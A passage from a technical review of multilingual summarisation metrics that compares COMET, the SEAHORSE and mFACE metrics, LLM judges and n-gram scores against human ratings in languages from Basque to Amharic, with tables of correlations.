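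With this fixed margin, 35 per cent of the combinations of metric, language and quality passed, after correction for multiple tests. With margins based on how much the experts' individual ratings differed, only 9 per cent passed, and none of these involved fluency or consistency. The experts had agreed most closely on those two qualities, so the margins were narrow, typically 0.013 for consistency and 0.018 for fluency, compared with 0.049 for coherence. A combination that fails the test may still be nearly equivalent, so the results are a reason for caution about translated ratings but do not prove that they are useless.

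Some of the damage comes from the metrics. The ROUGE-1 scores of the English summaries had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with those of their German translations, but only 0.20 for Russian and 0.13 for Hindi. BLEU, which also counts matching words, had correlations of 0.76 for Russian and 0.63 for Hindi, so the translations cannot have been bad enough to explain ROUGE's low correlations. The more likely cause is a ROUGE program that discards non-Latin letters.

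Krubiński and Pecina overstate their evidence when they read their results as confirming that ratings no longer hold once summaries are translated. The multilingual version's coherence, consistency and fluency outputs did much worse than those of the pretrained COMES, which had only English summary ratings. But Multi_SummEval measures only content, so the low correlations could also mean that these outputs had become better at measuring something else. The relevance output is the fairest test, and its average correlation over the ten comparisons rose slightly, from 0.20 to 0.22. It improved most in Spanish and fell in Turkish. Braun and colleagues did not test Turkish, but they found that more distant languages such as Hindi and Russian fared worse than German or French. Translated ratings are therefore probably least reliable for many of the languages that have no ratings of their own. The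 alternative is to rate summaries in their original language, as was done for the 96,000 summaries in SEAHORSE.

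## SEAHORSE: metrics trained on 96,000 rated summaries (2023)

For *SEAHORSE*, researchers at Google had people rate 96,645 summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and trained one metric for each of the six qualities the raters judged. COMES had ratings for summaries of only 100 articles and could memorise them. SEAHORSE covers about 32,000 articles, so it is a much fairer test of training a metric on summaries, although the researchers did not compare their metrics with COMET.

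### The summaries and the six questions

The articles come from four public collections: XSum and XL-Sum (BBC news), MLSum (newspapers) and WikiLingua (how-to guides). English has 22,339 rated summaries, and the other five languages have between 14,542 and 15,418 each, with Turkish having the most. Turkish is the only one of the six that Mondshine and colleagues class as low-resource, and it has about three times as many ratings in SEAHORSE as in COMET-22's training data.

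Each summary is either the collection's own reference or the output of one of eight models. Three of the models are versions of T5, which writes only English, and three are versions of its multilingual successor, mT5. The other two are versions of PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, one prompted with a single example and one fine-tuned. The researchers stopped training one T5 and one mT5 model after 250 steps so that the collection would include plenty of bad summaries.

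The raters were full-time annotators. Each first rated 20 to 30 summaries from a set with agreed answers, and those who did badly got feedback and another round of practice. In the main task, a rater read the summary alone and said whether it was comprehensible, free of unnecessary repetition, and grammatical. If it was incomprehensible, the rater skipped the remaining questions. The rater then read the article and said whether it supported everything in the summary (attribution), whether the summary captured the main ideas, and whether it represented the article concisely. Raters could answer yes, no or unsure. The table gives the share of yes answers for five of the nine sources.

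| Source | Comprehensible | No repetition | Grammatical | Attribution | Main ideas | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 97% | 97% | 91% | 54% | 68% | 43% |
| mT5 small, 250 steps | 71% | 43% | 59% | 27% | 19% | 10% |
| mT5 XXL | 96% | 94% | 88% | 55% | 65% | 43% |
| PaLM, one example | 88% | 85% | 79% | 71% | 57% | 47% |
| PaLM, fine-tuned | 98% | 98% | 90% | 69% | 71% | 56% |

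Raters found unsupported material in almost half of the references, and on the last three questions the references did worse than fine-tuned PaLM. This is a problem for any metric that measures closeness to a reference, as COMET does. The raters never compared a summary with the reference, so a summary could get good ratings without resembling it. PaLM with one example scored highest on attribution, partly because it copies. In 14 per cent of its summaries, the first fifth repeats the beginning of the article word for word.

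### Agreement between raters

Most summaries had one rater. For a subset, the researchers collected two more ratings, and any two raters gave the same answer 82 per cent of the time.

| Question | Same answer | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | 93% | 0.49 |
| No repetition | 97% | 0.87 |
| Grammatical | 89% | 0.35 |
| Attribution | 73% | 0.47 |
| Main ideas | 68% | 0.40 |
| Concise | 72% | 0.41 |

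Raters agreed often on grammar, but it has the lowest alpha because nearly all the summaries are grammatical. If two raters each said yes to 90 per cent of summaries at random, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent. Alpha measures only the agreement beyond that level. With 89 per cent observed agreement, alpha would be 1 − 0.11/0.18, or 0.39, close to the actual figure. Agreement in Turkish was about the same as in the other languages, at 82 per cent overall.

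### Why the training articles come from validation sets

Collections such as XL-Sum are split into training data, validation data for choosing a system's settings, and test data for the final result. Earlier rating campaigns, including SummEval, had people rate summaries of test articles. A metric trained on those ratings has learned from the test set. If a developer uses it to choose a system's settings, the system may do better on the test set than it would on new articles.

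The SEAHORSE researchers therefore took their training articles from the validation sets and used articles from the test sets only to test the metrics. After they removed duplicate ratings and "unsure" answers, 88,280 rated summaries remained across training, validation and testing.

### One model per question

The researchers fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a text-generating model with 13 billion parameters, separately for each question. The model reads the article and the summary as one text and learns to write "1" if the rater said yes and "0" if the rater said no. It scores new summaries between 0 and 1. For example, it gave 0.15 to a summary containing the instruction "Make your face feel emotional", which the article did not support, and 0.98 to a faithful rewording of an article's first line. ROUGE-L, computed against the article, ranked the unsupported summary in the top fifth of its scores and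 the faithful one in the bottom tenth.

| | COMET-22 | SEAHORSE metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Texts read | source, output and reference, each separately | article and summary together |
| Length limit | 512 tokens for each text | 2,048 tokens in total |
| Result | one overall score | one score from each of six models |
| Ratings | about a million, all of translations | 88,280 before splitting, all of summaries |
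| Parameters | 581 million | 13 billion per question |

The most important difference for summaries is probably that mT5 processes the article and summary together, which lets it match a name or number in the summary to where it occurs in the article. COMET reduces each text to one vector before comparing them, so its regressor cannot look up a particular claim in the article.

The training objective differs too. COMET's estimator reduces the squared error between its prediction and the rating. A text-generating model normally learns by reducing cross-entropy, which for a yes-or-no answer is

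$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to yes. Suppose that the rater said yes. If the model's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the squared error rises only from 0.81 to 0.98, but the cross-entropy doubles from 2.30 to 4.61. Cross-entropy therefore keeps pushing the model away from confident mistakes.

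### Results on the SEAHORSE test set

The table gives Pearson correlations with the raters' answers. The ceiling is a rough estimate from the square-root rule applied earlier to the African translations, using alpha in place of the correlation between two raters. AUC is the probability that a summary rated yes scores higher than one rated no.

| Question | Rough ceiling | mT5 XXL | mT5 Large | ROUGE-L | AUC, mT5 XXL |
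|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| No repetition | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| Grammatical | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.37 | −0.03 | 0.84 |
| Attribution | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| Main ideas | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Concise | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The XXL metrics reach between 74 and 92 per cent of the ceiling. Size explains a modest part of this, since mT5 Large, with 1.2 billion parameters, averages 0.50 over the six questions and XXL averages 0.57.

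Some of the correlation may come from recognising a summary's source, because the same nine sources appear in the training and test data. Giving every summary its source's average rating would produce a correlation of about 0.52 for repetition and 0.32 for attribution, assuming equal numbers of summaries from the six sources used in all languages. The trained metrics reached 0.86 and 0.59, so they must also distinguish between summaries from the same source.

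ROUGE-L is a very weak baseline here. SEAHORSE computes it between the summary and the article, so it mostly measures copying. The paper leaves out BERTScore and BLEURT because they need a reference, and it does not test COMET, although COMET had reference-free versions by then.

Casola and colleagues tested COMET-22 on the same test set, so the results are loosely comparable. COMET's Pearson correlation averaged 0.31 over the six questions and the five languages other than English, well below the SEAHORSE metrics' 0.57. But on comprehensibility, COMET's correlation in Turkish was 0.65, higher than the SEAHORSE metric's 0.52 over all six languages.

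Casola and colleagues also improved COMET slightly without training it. They computed the average difference between the English vectors and the others from 500 sentences in each language and their English translations, then averaged these differences over the five languages. Adding this vector to COMET's text vectors with a weight of −2.5, which moves them away from English, raised the average correlation from 0.31 to 0.33. The correlation rose in all five languages, most in Spanish (0.27 to 0.30). The vector was computed from the same five languages, so the result does not show whether it would help in others.

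Neither comparison shows how much the summary ratings contribute, because the SEAHORSE metrics also differ from COMET in their pretrained model and inputs. *EuroBERT* (2025), a paper on encoders for European languages, comes closer to isolating their effect because it trained XLM-R, COMET's encoder, on SEAHORSE. It averaged the six answers into one score and put the summary before the article, so that a short length limit would cut only the article. XLM-R's average Spearman correlation was roughly 0.6 to 0.7, which is not directly comparable with COMET's 0.31 because an average of six answers is easier to predict than a single answer. Running MetricX on SEAHORSE would be the reverse test, since its 2023 version started from mT5, like the SEAHORSE metrics, but was trained on translation ratings.

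### mFACE and its 45 languages

The six SEAHORSE languages all have plenty of text for pretraining by most standards. To test the metrics in other languages, the researchers used mFACE, a set of ratings from *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation* (Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues, 2022). It covers all 45 languages of XL-Sum, including Amharic, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. For 100 articles per language, people rated the reference summary and the summaries of six models, or about 700 summaries per language. Three people rated each summary, and all raters had first scored at least 85 per cent on a 25-question screening test.

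The raters answered three questions. Before reading the article, they scored from 1 to 3 how understandable the summary was (quality). They then said whether the article supported all of the summary (attribution) and whether the summary was good (informativeness), meaning that it was accurate and fluent and captured the important points.

Averaged over the languages, only 31 per cent of the references were fully supported by the article, and only 27 per cent counted as good summaries. For the best model, the figures were 52 and 45 per cent. XL-Sum uses an article's opening sentence as its summary, which may contain details missing from the rest of the article. Most of the references in the study by Mondshine and colleagues also came from XL-Sum, so COMET and the other reference-based metrics in that study relied on poor references.

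SEAHORSE also includes metrics trained on these ratings, one mT5 XXL model per question, and tested on a tenth of the data. Their Pearson correlations with the human ratings were 0.38 for quality, 0.57 for attribution and 0.53 for informativeness, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 for ROUGE. Metrics trained on human ratings of summaries in low-resource languages existed more than two years before Mondshine and colleagues hypothesised that a metric trained on summaries would do better.

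SEAHORSE applied its metrics to mFACE without further training. It used the comprehensibility metric for quality, the attribution metric for attribution, and the conciseness metric for informativeness. The table gives Pearson correlations for quality, attribution and informativeness, in that order. The two datasets share five languages (English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese).

| Metric | Five shared languages | All 45 languages |
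|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L against the article | 0.02 / 0.14 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.09 / 0.09 |
| Inference model (mT5 XXL) | – / 0.45 / – | – / 0.34 / – |
| SEAHORSE metrics | 0.09 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.15 / 0.52 / 0.40 |
| Metrics trained on mFACE | 0.25 / 0.51 / 0.47 | 0.35 / 0.52 / 0.47 |

An inference model predicts whether one text follows from another. This one was trained on XNLI, a collection of text pairs in 15 languages.

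#### Attribution carries over to new languages

Over all 45 languages, the SEAHORSE metric and the one trained on mFACE itself both score 0.52. The mFACE metric had an advantage because its training ratings came from the same campaign as the test ratings and included all the test languages. But the SEAHORSE metric benefits from the two datasets defining attribution in the same way.

The SEAHORSE metric and the inference model are both versions of mT5 XXL, so comparing them isolates the effect of the training data. Training on rated summaries raised the correlation over all languages from 0.34 to 0.52, which is the clearest evidence in the paper that task-specific training helps a summary metric. The evidence is mixed in the five shared languages, where the SEAHORSE metric has the higher correlation (0.50 against 0.45) but the inference model has the higher AUC (0.82 against 0.79).

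mT5's pretraining probably contributes to the transfer. The pretraining text covers 101 languages, including many of the mFACE languages for which the metric had no ratings. The paper does not compare languages that mT5 covers with languages it does not.

#### Quality and informativeness carry over less well

A lack of ratings in a language seems to hurt the SEAHORSE metric on informativeness. It does slightly better than the mFACE metric in the five shared languages (0.50 against 0.47) but worse over all 45 (0.40 against 0.47).

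New languages cannot be the main cause of the weak result for quality, because the correlation is even lower in the shared languages (0.09) than over all 45 (0.15). The questions differ slightly, since SEAHORSE asks only whether a summary is comprehensible, while mFACE also lowers the score for repetition and bad grammar. Most mFACE summaries were also easy to understand, which leaves little variation to predict.

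The SEAHORSE metric has a higher AUC for quality over all languages than the mFACE metric (0.70 against 0.61), but its Pearson correlation is less than half as high. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the SEAHORSE metric may rank summaries fairly well but space its scores very differently from the ratings.

#### What the mFACE test leaves open

The paper reports one figure for all 45 languages, which does not show how the metrics did in Yoruba or Amharic. Pooling the languages may also have raised the figure. Aharoni and colleagues found that raters marked far fewer summaries as fully supported in Hausa and Yoruba than on average, so a metric could raise its pooled figure by giving low attribution scores to every summary in those two languages.

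The metrics were tested on new languages but in a familiar genre. All of mFACE is BBC news from XL-Sum, which also supplied more than a third of the SEAHORSE summaries, and most of the rated systems in mFACE are versions of mT5. SEAHORSE names low-resource languages as future work, because the researchers chose its six languages by how much summarisation data was available.

#### English benchmarks for attribution

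The researchers also tested the attribution metric on TRUE, a set of English datasets labelled for factual consistency. Its average AUC on the five summarisation datasets was 0.88, compared with 0.81 for an English inference model of similar size. On SummEval, the dataset behind COMES, it scored 0.87 and the inference model 0.79. The inference model was slightly ahead on three dialogue datasets (0.87 against 0.84), so training on rated summaries helped most on summaries.

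### Newer metrics and low-resource languages

Human judges can be hard to recruit for less-resourced languages, according to *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025). Developers of newer metrics have therefore mostly used ratings in English or labels made by a language model. These metrics also have to compete with current LLM judges. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026), LLM judges reached Spearman correlations of about 0.6 with human ratings of summaries in ten languages.

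The strongest result with figures for low-resource languages comes from Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*. Their method, UCS, needs human labels only in English:

1. An LLM reads a description of the task and lists general concepts, such as accuracy and hallucination. For each concept it writes one or more questions in English.
2. The LLM answers every question for each summary with a score from 1 to 10, and the method averages the scores within each concept.
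3. A small neural network, trained on the English part of mFACE, turns these averages into a verdict on whether the summary is faithful to the article.
4. The same network then judges summaries in other languages without further training.

Only the third step trains on human ratings. If two concepts average 9 and 3 for an English summary that raters called unfaithful, the network can learn that a high score on one concept does not make up for a low score on the other, and apply this to Swahili.

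Sheth and colleagues tested the method on mFACE in eight languages other than English, using the open model Qwen3-235B as the LLM. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on faithful summaries and the accuracy on unfaithful ones. Chance is 50 per cent. RocketEval, which gives the LLM a checklist, was the best of the six baselines on average.

| Language | Plain prompt | RocketEval | UCS |
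|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 54.7 | 61.2 | 64.7 |
| Burmese | 70.2 | 69.2 | 67.7 |
| Swahili | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 |
| Thai | 72.6 | 74.9 | 75.1 |
| Hindi | 68.0 | 66.9 | 70.0 |
| Arabic | 69.7 | 72.9 | 74.6 |
| French | 74.3 | 75.4 | 82.4 |
| Spanish | 77.9 | 78.1 | 85.5 |
| Average | 70.1 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

UCS leads by 2.9 points on average, but French and Spanish account for more than half of that lead. In Amharic, Burmese and Swahili the average lead over RocketEval is only 1.3 points, and in Burmese the plain prompt does best. Amharic remains hard for every method. The test covers only faithfulness, and the baselines do not include the SEAHORSE attribution metric. That metric has an AUC of 0.81 on all of mFACE but no published balanced accuracy to compare with these figures.

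Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025) used no human ratings in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*. An LLM writes a faithful summary of an article, then rewrites the article to contradict the original and summarises the false version, which gives sentences with known labels. The model being trained judges each sentence and explains its verdict, and the researchers fine-tune it on the judgements that match the labels. Training on English alone raised balanced accuracy by an average of 7.8 points over the starting models, compared with 6.2 points for the best mixtures of languages.

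Adding the test language to the training data helped only when the starting model was good at that language. For languages in which the model scored below 65 per cent on a general knowledge test, adding the language was associated with lower accuracy. Synthetic ratings in a low-resource language may therefore do harm if the model that generates them handles the language badly. Alfano and colleagues did not test African languages. On the Arabic part of mFACE, the training raised one model from 64.2 to 72.7 per cent but lowered a stronger one from 72.8 to 72.0.

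OmniScore (Alam, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*) has the widest coverage, with training data of 539,015 texts in 107 languages, rated by GPT-4.1. Its design is close to that of COMES, with one encoder of fewer than a billion parameters and four outputs, here for informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness. Only 98,484 of the texts are summaries, in 11 languages that include Gujarati, Nepali and Punjabi. Alam and colleagues test OmniScore against human ratings of summaries in only Arabic, Bengali, English and Hindi.

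GPT-4.1's ratings of summaries also look very different from human ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4.1 gave the training summaries an average of 1.62 for informativeness, while human raters gave the test summaries 4.24, although both sets come from XL-Sum. GPT-4.1 may have penalised one-sentence summaries for leaving out most of the article. A constant difference would not affect a correlation, but it would mislead anyone who read the score as a human rating.

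## Metric comparisons on summaries in Indian languages, Basque and Spanish (2025)

Few studies have compared COMET, n-gram metrics and recent LLM judges with the same human ratings of summaries outside English. Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, did so for six Indian languages. They also tested translations, so their results show whether COMET ranks as well among metrics on summaries as it does on translations, which it was built to evaluate. Barnes, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Summarization Metrics for Spanish and Basque*, rated summaries in two languages with very different amounts of available text, but they tested neither COMET nor any other metric trained on translation ratings.

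### Six Indian languages and 29 metrics

Kulkarni and colleagues studied four Indo-Aryan languages (Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Gujarati) and two Dravidian ones (Tamil and Telugu). For each language, they drew 150 BBC articles from XL-Sum and 150 English sentences from FLORES-200, a standard translation test set. Three systems summarised the articles and translated the sentences: GPT-4o mini, Command R+ and a model from AI4Bharat, a group that builds models for Indian languages. Two native speakers per language rated every output from 1 to 5, judging translations on adequacy (whether the meaning is intact) and fluency, and summaries on faithfulness, focus, coverage and coherence. The researchers then dropped outputs on which the raters disagreed strongly, leaving 2,571 summaries and 2,604 translations.

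The table gives Pearson correlations over single outputs. "Content" averages faithfulness, focus and coverage.

| Metric | Translations | Summaries, content | Summaries, coherence | Summaries, all four criteria | All four, without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 0.345 | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.263 | 0.253 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge, English prompt | 0.314 | 0.260 | 0.240 | 0.255 | 0.253 |
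| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.329 | 0.261 | 0.202 | 0.246 | 0.246 |
| ROUGE-2 recall | 0.218 | 0.262 | 0.141 | 0.232 | 0.236 |
| COMET | 0.303 | 0.235 | 0.204 | 0.227 | 0.244 |
| chrF | 0.233 | 0.239 | 0.120 | 0.210 | 0.207 |
| BERTScore | 0.277 | 0.233 | 0.119 | 0.204 | 0.202 |
| BLEURT | 0.327 | 0.200 | 0.163 | 0.191 | 0.196 |
| XCOMET | 0.310 | −0.021 | −0.006 | −0.017 | −0.015 |

COMET ranks tenth of the 29 metrics on translations, but two of the nine ahead of it, MetricX-24 and a GPT-4.1 prompt called GEMBA, ran only on translations. Among the 27 metrics that ran on both tasks, COMET ranks eighth on translations and fifth on summaries, although its correlation falls from 0.30 to 0.23. The raters agreed more on summaries, so noisier ratings do not explain the fall. The correlation between the two raters' average scores ranged across languages from 0.74 to 0.93 for summaries and from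 0.44 to 0.87 for translations.

COMET ranks well on summaries almost entirely because of coherence, where only DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 do better. On content it is eighth, behind ROUGE-2 and chrF. The BERTScore row is the best of 144 versions built from four encoders, including the smaller XLM-R, and COMET leads it by 0.085 on coherence but only 0.002 on content. Training on translation ratings seems to have improved COMET's measurement of how well a text reads, but barely improved its measurement of whether a summary picks the right facts. Casola and colleagues found the same pattern on SEAHORSE, where COMET was strong on comprehensibility and weak on whether the article supports the summary.

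Several features of the comparison favour the other metrics over COMET. The researchers chose ROUGE-2 recall from 48 ROUGE variants, and the BERTScore version from 144, by how well they matched these same ratings, but tested only one version of COMET. The LLM judges could read both the article and the human summary. One judge, GPT-4.1, comes from the same company as GPT-4o mini, one of the systems being judged, though DeepSeek-V3, which has no such connection, did just as well.

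The gaps are also small. If two metrics' scores correlate at 0.5, as assumed earlier for the eight-language study, the standard error of a difference between them is about 0.02 here. DeepSeek-V3 leads COMET by 0.035, a little under two standard errors, and the order of third, fourth and fifth place is uncertain.

The system-level results add very little because there were only three systems. Most metrics, including BLEU, have a perfect Kendall's tau, but a random ordering would achieve that one time in six.

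#### XCOMET fails on summaries

XCOMET did slightly better than COMET on translations, but its scores for summaries are unrelated to the ratings. Kulkarni and colleagues do not explain this, and they do not say whether they gave the COMET models the article as source. If they did, that is a likely cause, because leaving out parts of the source, as a summary does, would be a serious fault in a translation.

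A later study, *VoxSumm* (Jeon, Maltais and colleagues, 2026), offers some support. It built a test of spoken news summaries in 24 languages and scored the same summaries with XCOMET twice. When XCOMET compared each summary only with its reference, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.339 and the much smaller Gemma 4 averaged 0.224. When XCOMET also received the article, the averages were 0.279 and 0.211, so the gap between the strong and the weak system shrank from 0.115 to 0.068. Studies that apply a COMET model to summaries should therefore state what it received as source.

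#### Outliers

Kulkarni and colleagues repeated every calculation without outliers, which they defined by the distance of a rating from the median:

$$z = \frac{s - \text{median}(s)}{\text{MAD}}, \qquad \text{MAD} = 1.483 \cdot \text{median}\,|s - \text{median}(s)|$$

A rating counts as an outlier if *z* is above 3.5 or below −3.5. The ratings 1, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 have a median of 4 and a MAD of 0.74, so the rating of 1 has a *z* of −4.0 and is excluded. Medians work well here because a single extreme rating barely changes them but can change a mean and standard deviation a lot.

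The rule removed 83 faithfulness ratings, 100 focus ratings, 61 coverage ratings and no coherence ratings. Nearly all the removed ratings were in Bengali and Gujarati. Most metrics then did worse on faithfulness and focus, but COMET improved on both and on coverage. COMET's average over all four criteria rose from 0.227 to 0.244, and it moved up to fourth place, just behind Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-V3's average fell from 0.263 to 0.253.

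The second set of figures, without outliers, is not cleaner than the first. Bengali summaries had the highest ratings, so the outliers there must be unusually bad summaries, not errors in the data. COMET's correlation rises without them, which suggests that it gave some of these bad summaries good scores. Developers want a metric to catch such summaries, and part of the LLM judges' lead comes from doing so. Some of the percentage changes also make small differences look large. LASER, an embedding metric, gained 79 per cent on faithfulness, but only from 0.048 to 0.086.

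#### Damaged texts

The researchers also altered human-written texts and measured how far COMET's scores fell. Shuffling words lowered scores the most for translations, and removing a key sentence lowered them the most for summaries. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the scores little, as they should. Negating the verbs lowered the scores sharply only in Tamil and Telugu. In the four Indo-Aryan languages the scores barely changed, so a summary that states the opposite of its reference can keep nearly the same score.

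### BASSE: Basque and Spanish summaries

Barnes and colleagues collected 45 news articles from the Basque newspaper *Berria* and 45 from the Spanish newspaper *El País*. Five LLMs (Claude, GPT-4o, Reka, Command R+ and Llama 3.1) summarised each article with four different prompts, which gave 1,800 summaries. The full collection, called BASSE, also includes the newspapers' own subheads and 150 summaries written by the raters, for a total of 2,040.

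Linguists and engineers with long experience of rating text scored the summaries from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Four come from SummEval: coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The fifth, 5W1H, asks whether the summary covers who, what, when, where, why and how. After two practice rounds on the same summaries, agreement on new ones was fairly good in Basque (Krippendorff's alpha 0.44 to 0.72) and poor in Spanish (0.19 to 0.39). The Spanish figures are low partly because nearly all the summaries were good, as with grammar in SEAHORSE. Pairs of Spanish raters still gave the same fluency score 83 to 90 per cent of the time.

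The table gives system-level Spearman correlations, with Basque before the slash and Spanish after it. Each combination of an LLM and a prompt counts as one system, and the Kendall's tau values in the paper are consistent with 20 systems.

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | 5W1H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.63 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.44 | 0.68 / −0.07 | 0.53 / 0.02 | 0.07 / −0.14 |
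| ROUGE-L | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.13 / 0.39 | 0.50 / −0.34 | 0.68 / 0.48 | 0.02 / −0.48 |
| chrF | −0.27 / −0.16 | 0.19 / −0.23 | 0.11 / 0.13 | −0.03 / −0.11 | 0.52 / 0.54 |
| BERTScore, precision | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.07 / 0.32 | 0.24 / −0.05 | 0.74 / 0.80 | −0.40 / −0.74 |
| Length of the summary | −0.41 / −0.58 | −0.32 / −0.35 | −0.23 / 0.02 | −0.89 / −0.62 | 0.42 / 0.66 |
| Selene Mini (open judge) | 0.23 / 0.10 | 0.29 / −0.02 | 0.09 / −0.20 | −0.15 / 0.04 | 0.81 / 0.56 |
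| Qwen2.5 72B (open judge) | 0.20 / 0.22 | 0.06 / −0.05 | 0.18 / −0.10 | −0.38 / −0.11 | 0.68 / 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.79 / 0.58 | 0.51 / −0.11 | 0.47 / −0.28 | −0.10 / −0.18 | 0.87 / 0.78 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.91 / 0.72 | 0.57 / 0.11 | 0.76 / −0.06 | 0.51 / 0.22 | 0.86 / 0.88 |

GPT-4o is the best judge overall. In Basque it has the highest correlation on coherence, consistency and fluency, but GPT-4o mini narrowly beats it on 5W1H. In Spanish GPT-4o leads only on 5W1H. The open judges do well on 5W1H and poorly on nearly everything else. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters is no better than the version with 7 billion.

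Barnes and colleagues rank "criteria-specific" metrics between the proprietary and the open judges. These are general metrics and simple text statistics that happen to correlate with one criterion and fail on others. The length of a Basque summary predicts its relevance rating better than any judge does, with a correlation of −0.89, because raters had instructions to penalise surplus information. But optimising for length alone would favour one-word summaries. BERTScore's precision also correlates with relevance in both Basque and Spanish, and it falls as coverage of the six questions rises.

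With only 20 systems, the correlations are very uncertain. A Spearman correlation of 0.91 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.78 to 0.96, and one of 0.50 has an interval of about 0.06 to 0.78. The systems are also not very independent. The prompt that asked for the six questions produced bullet lists, which score lower for coherence under the guidelines. Basque summaries from that prompt averaged 2.62 for coherence, compared with 3.61 to 3.82 for the other three prompts. A metric that only detected bullet lists would therefore correlate well with the coherence ratings. GPT-4o also wrote a fifth of the LLM summaries, and human raters liked these best, so any bias towards its own output would have raised its correlation with their ratings.

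### Does the ranking change as resources shrink?

Automatic evaluation in BASSE gets higher correlations in Basque than in Spanish, although Basque has fewer resources, because the Basque summaries vary more in fluency. GPT-4o's average correlation over the five criteria is 0.72 in Basque and 0.37 in Spanish, and ROUGE-L's is 0.41 and 0.14. Command R+ writes poor Basque and fluent Spanish, so its four Basque systems averaged between 2.30 and 2.95 for fluency, while the other 16 were all above 3. In Spanish, 19 of the 20 systems averaged between 4.83 and 5.00. The exception, at 2.69, was Claude with a prompt that often made it answer in English. The differences among the other 19 are less than 0.2 points and mostly noise, so no metric can rank those systems well.

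The results for Prometheus 2, another open judge, support the same conclusion. It did slightly better in Basque than in Spanish, although its base model officially supports Spanish and not Basque. On coherence and 5W1H, the two criteria where systems differed clearly in both languages, the ranking of the metrics is broadly stable. GPT-4o is at or near the top, BERTScore's precision correlates closely with coherence, and the open judges correlate only with 5W1H.

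In the Indian languages, the metrics' correlation with raters does not follow the resources available for each language either. Of the six languages, Hindi has by far the most text in XLM-R's pretraining data, and Marathi and Gujarati have the least. The best metrics correlated most with raters in Telugu, which falls between them, and least in Hindi for translations and in Marathi for summaries. The LLM judges followed the same pattern. Rater agreement partly explains this, since the Telugu raters agreed most on translations (0.87) and were among the most consistent on summaries (0.89). Hindi translations were also the best of the six, so they had fewer faults to detect.

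Results for these languages cannot show how the metrics perform in the languages with the fewest resources. XLM-R's pretraining covered all seven of the languages discussed here that have fewer resources than Spanish, and Kulkarni and colleagues name the smaller Indian languages as a gap in their study. For translation, COMET's performance dropped sharply only in languages that its encoder had never seen.

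### LLM judges on low-resource summaries in 2026

LLM judges have become a common choice for languages without rated data, often with little checking. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed computational linguistics papers up to November 2025. Of the 650 that used or studied LLM judges, 33 did so in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of those 33, eight covered summaries and only one combined the verdicts of several judges. The evidence is better for translation, where judges given a few examples rivalled trained metrics on African languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) compared prompts for four open judges on several tasks, but its only human ratings outside English were of African-language translations. On these, Spearman correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.46, and the best prompt differed between judges.

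For summaries, the signs that LLM judges may be unreliable come mostly from their disagreement with other metrics. In *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages*, Palen-Michel and Lignos scored summaries in languages such as Amharic, Khmer and Sorani Kurdish with M-Prometheus, an open judge tuned mainly on six languages. It scored the output of a large LLM, Aya-Expanse, above that of a fine-tuned mT5, which had higher ROUGE and BERTScore. Its scores agreed fairly well with the other metrics in English but much less in the smaller languages. Without human ratings, it is unclear whether M-Prometheus was wrong or detected qualities that word overlap doesn't measure.

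A metric's agreement with human ratings can also depend on who gives the ratings. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) re-examined the 1,600 English summaries of SummEval, which both experts and crowd workers had rated. One judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'. Each group's average ratings were reliable, so the usual corrections for noise would not reveal a problem. This matters for small languages, where researchers often have to use whichever raters are available. For example, Gemini 1.0 Pro's poor result in the eight-language study is based on ratings from crowd workers and students.

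Fluency is a weak point for LLM judges even in English. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) measured agreement between two open judges and the SummEval experts. Alpha was between 0.48 and 0.64 on coherence, consistency and relevance, but on fluency it was −0.42 for Gemma 3 and −0.11 for Qwen 3.5. The researchers suspect that their instructions caused the low fluency agreement, because they penalised formatting problems and every summary in SummEval is in lower case. BASSE's raters and judges used nearly the same definition of fluency.

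#### The correlation of 0.98

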